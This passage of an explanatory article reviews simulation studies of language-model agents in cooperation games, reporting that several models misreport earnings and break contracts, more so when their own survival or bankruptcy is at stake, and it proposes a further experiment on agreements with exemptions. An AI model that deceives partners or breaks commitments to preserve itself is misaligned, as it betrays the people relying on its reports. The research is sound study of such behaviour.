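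The researchers tested nine models available by early 2025 and gave them no explicit goal. The models couldn't talk to their partner, a program that either always cooperated or always cheated. In one version of the game, an agent reported either all its earnings or none, while in another it could report any amount. The table gives averages across the nine models, calculated from each model's published results.

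| What the agent could report, and its partner | Honesty without bankruptcy | Honesty with bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, honest partner | 48% | 32% |
| All or nothing, cheating partner | 12% | 11% |
| Any amount, honest partner | 100% | 92% |
| Any amount, cheating partner | 65% | 58% |

Honesty here means the share of rounds with a truthful report in the all-or-nothing version, and the share of earnings reported in the other. The risk of bankruptcy reduced honesty on average, but the effect varied widely between models. With an honest partner in the all-or-nothing version, honesty fell from 100% to 0% for o3-mini and from 100% to 60% for GPT-4o. It stayed at 100% for GPT-4o-mini and rose from 7% to 37% for DeepSeek-V3. Each figure comes from only five runs. Bankruptcy also ended a run early, so the averages with and without the risk may cover different numbers of rounds.

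On average across all the scenarios, including those about privacy and pollution, every model behaved less ethically when its survival was at risk. The need to survive doesn't fully explain this. In the all-or-nothing game, an honest agent with an honest partner receives half of their joint earnings, so honesty bankrupts it only if they earn less than 40 together. With a cheating partner, it receives a quarter, so honesty bankrupts it if they earn less than 80. Honesty is therefore riskier with a cheating partner, yet the models' honesty fell more with an honest one. This may be partly because the models were already so dishonest with cheating partners that their honesty could hardly fall further.

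In the version where agents could report any amount, they could keep back just enough to avoid bankruptcy, and honesty fell by only 7 or 8 percentage points. This fits the idea that agents in danger will stay closer to an agreement if it lets them take only what they need, but the two games also differ in other ways. Backmann and colleagues didn't include a contract that excused a partner facing bankruptcy, or a penalty for breaking it.

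The contract itself had some effect. When its partner was honest and there was no risk of bankruptcy, GPT-4o never cooperated in a neutral version of the all-or-nothing game but always did after signing the contract. In the same situation, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B never reported truthfully, with or without the contract.

### Sharing and rescue without an agreement

Programs can also learn to share without promising anything. *In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) simulates a tower with four floors, four agents and four units of food. Each agent may take 0, 1 or 2 units as the platform carrying the food passes, and the simulation reassigns floors after every round. An agent's hunger rises each round and falls when it eats. An agent that reaches maximum hunger dies.

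If everyone takes 2 units, the top two agents eat everything. Because floors are assigned at random, each agent gets 2 units half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 1. If everyone takes 1 unit, the average is the same. Sharing therefore brings no extra food, but it protects each agent from a fatal run of bad floors. An agent would still gain by taking 2 while the others take 1, unless it was on the bottom floor.

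The researchers gave each agent a trust score, T, between −1 and 1, which changes after every round by

α × support − β × dissatisfaction + γ × (long-term trust − T)

Support measures how favourable the latest outcome was for the agent, for example how much food others left, and dissatisfaction measures harm or unfairness. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each part. High trust leads an agent to take more moderate amounts. With this method, the success rate stayed above 90%, while two standard learning methods failed to reach stable cooperation. When all agents were forced to take 2 units for the first 200 episodes, the success rate took about 3,000 episodes to recover to more than 90%.

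An agent earned points only for what it ate and lost one point if it starved. These selfish rewards alone didn't produce the sharing, because the learning rule already linked trust to restraint. The agents could also starve in thousands of episodes while they learned, whereas a group whose members die only once needs cooperation from the start. The platform always carried exactly enough food for everyone, so an agent that had missed a meal and needed 2 units would have had to take another agent's share. The study has no agreement covering whether this was allowed.

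Other agents can also rescue a failing one by giving up some of their own resources. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), language-model agents use energy for every word they generate and regain it by answering questions correctly. An agent that runs out stops working until another agent donates energy. When the prompt told agents to maximise the group's total energy, they donated to revive others, and sometimes ran out themselves as a result. Agents could recommend actions to each other, but the recommendations weren't binding. Their generosity may depend on the prompt and on the fact that a donor that runs out can itself be revived.

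A group in severe trouble may not have time to negotiate help. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a survival game in which 16 language-model agents must cover their upkeep every turn. They made 11 or 12 trades in 60 turns when upkeep was 2, and 29 when it was 5. In a harsher series with upkeep at 15, all the agents died within 5 turns without trading. This may be partly due to chance, since even the highest trading rate would have produced only two or three trades in 5 turns. But 5 turns also leave little time to propose an exemption, argue about it and vote.

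### The missing experiment

None of these simulations compares an agreement that agents can break with the same agreement plus an exemption.

| Simulation | Could agents break the agreement? | What the rules allowed an agent in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tower with treaties | No | Either no limit or a limit of 2 units |
| GovSim-SelfGovern | Yes, but they lost the excess by default | Always enough to survive |
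| MoralSim | Yes, without a penalty | Nothing extra |
| Tower with trust scores | There was no agreement | Not applicable |

Blackledge and colleagues came closest to an exemption from punishment by giving weak offenders shorter bans, but their scheme also gave healthy offenders longer ones.

The lake could serve for a direct test. Suppose five agents sign a limit of 10 fish each for 20 rounds, can store what they don't eat, and can catch more than the limit if they choose. The others detect a breach with a known probability and bar the offender for three rounds. Now and then, an agent falls ill and needs 14 fish to survive the round. The researchers would run the same game with four different terms:

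- Under the strict agreement, the limit is always 10 and the group punishes every breach it detects.
- Under suspension, an ill agent has no limit.
- Under relaxation, an ill agent's limit rises to 14.
- Under forgiveness, the limit stays at 10, but the group doesn't punish an ill agent for taking up to 14. The agent must return the extra 4 fish after it recovers.

Without the duty to repay, an agent that only wants to survive would have the same choices under forgiveness as under relaxation. The illnesses should occur at the same times in every version, so that any difference in results comes from the agreement's terms. Besides counting deaths and fish, the researchers should record how many agents sign, how often healthy agents claim to be ill, and how many fish beyond 14 the ill agents take.

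The most informative comparison would be between the strict agreement and relaxation when everyone can see who is ill. If ill agents take 14 fish under both, the threat of punishment isn't restraining them, so excusing them loses no deterrence. If some keep to 10 under the strict agreement and die, the threat is restraining desperate agents, and the group has to decide whether saving those fish justifies the deaths. Suspension would show whether agents without a limit take only what they need, which the agents in the tower did not do.

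The experiment should also vary who can see an illness and how many agents fall ill together. Hiding illnesses would test whether false claims use up the fish that an exemption is meant to provide. The lake can't recover if all five agents take 14 fish at once, so an exemption that works well when one agent is ill could work worst when all five are ill.

Four terms, two levels of visibility and two patterns of illness make 16 combinations. An experiment would need about 70 runs per combination to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Rehm found in the plentiful lake, before correcting for multiple comparisons. The total would be about 1,100 runs for each model and prompt. Backmann and colleagues ran more than 1,400 games for $230 in 2025, though those games had only two players and no conversation.
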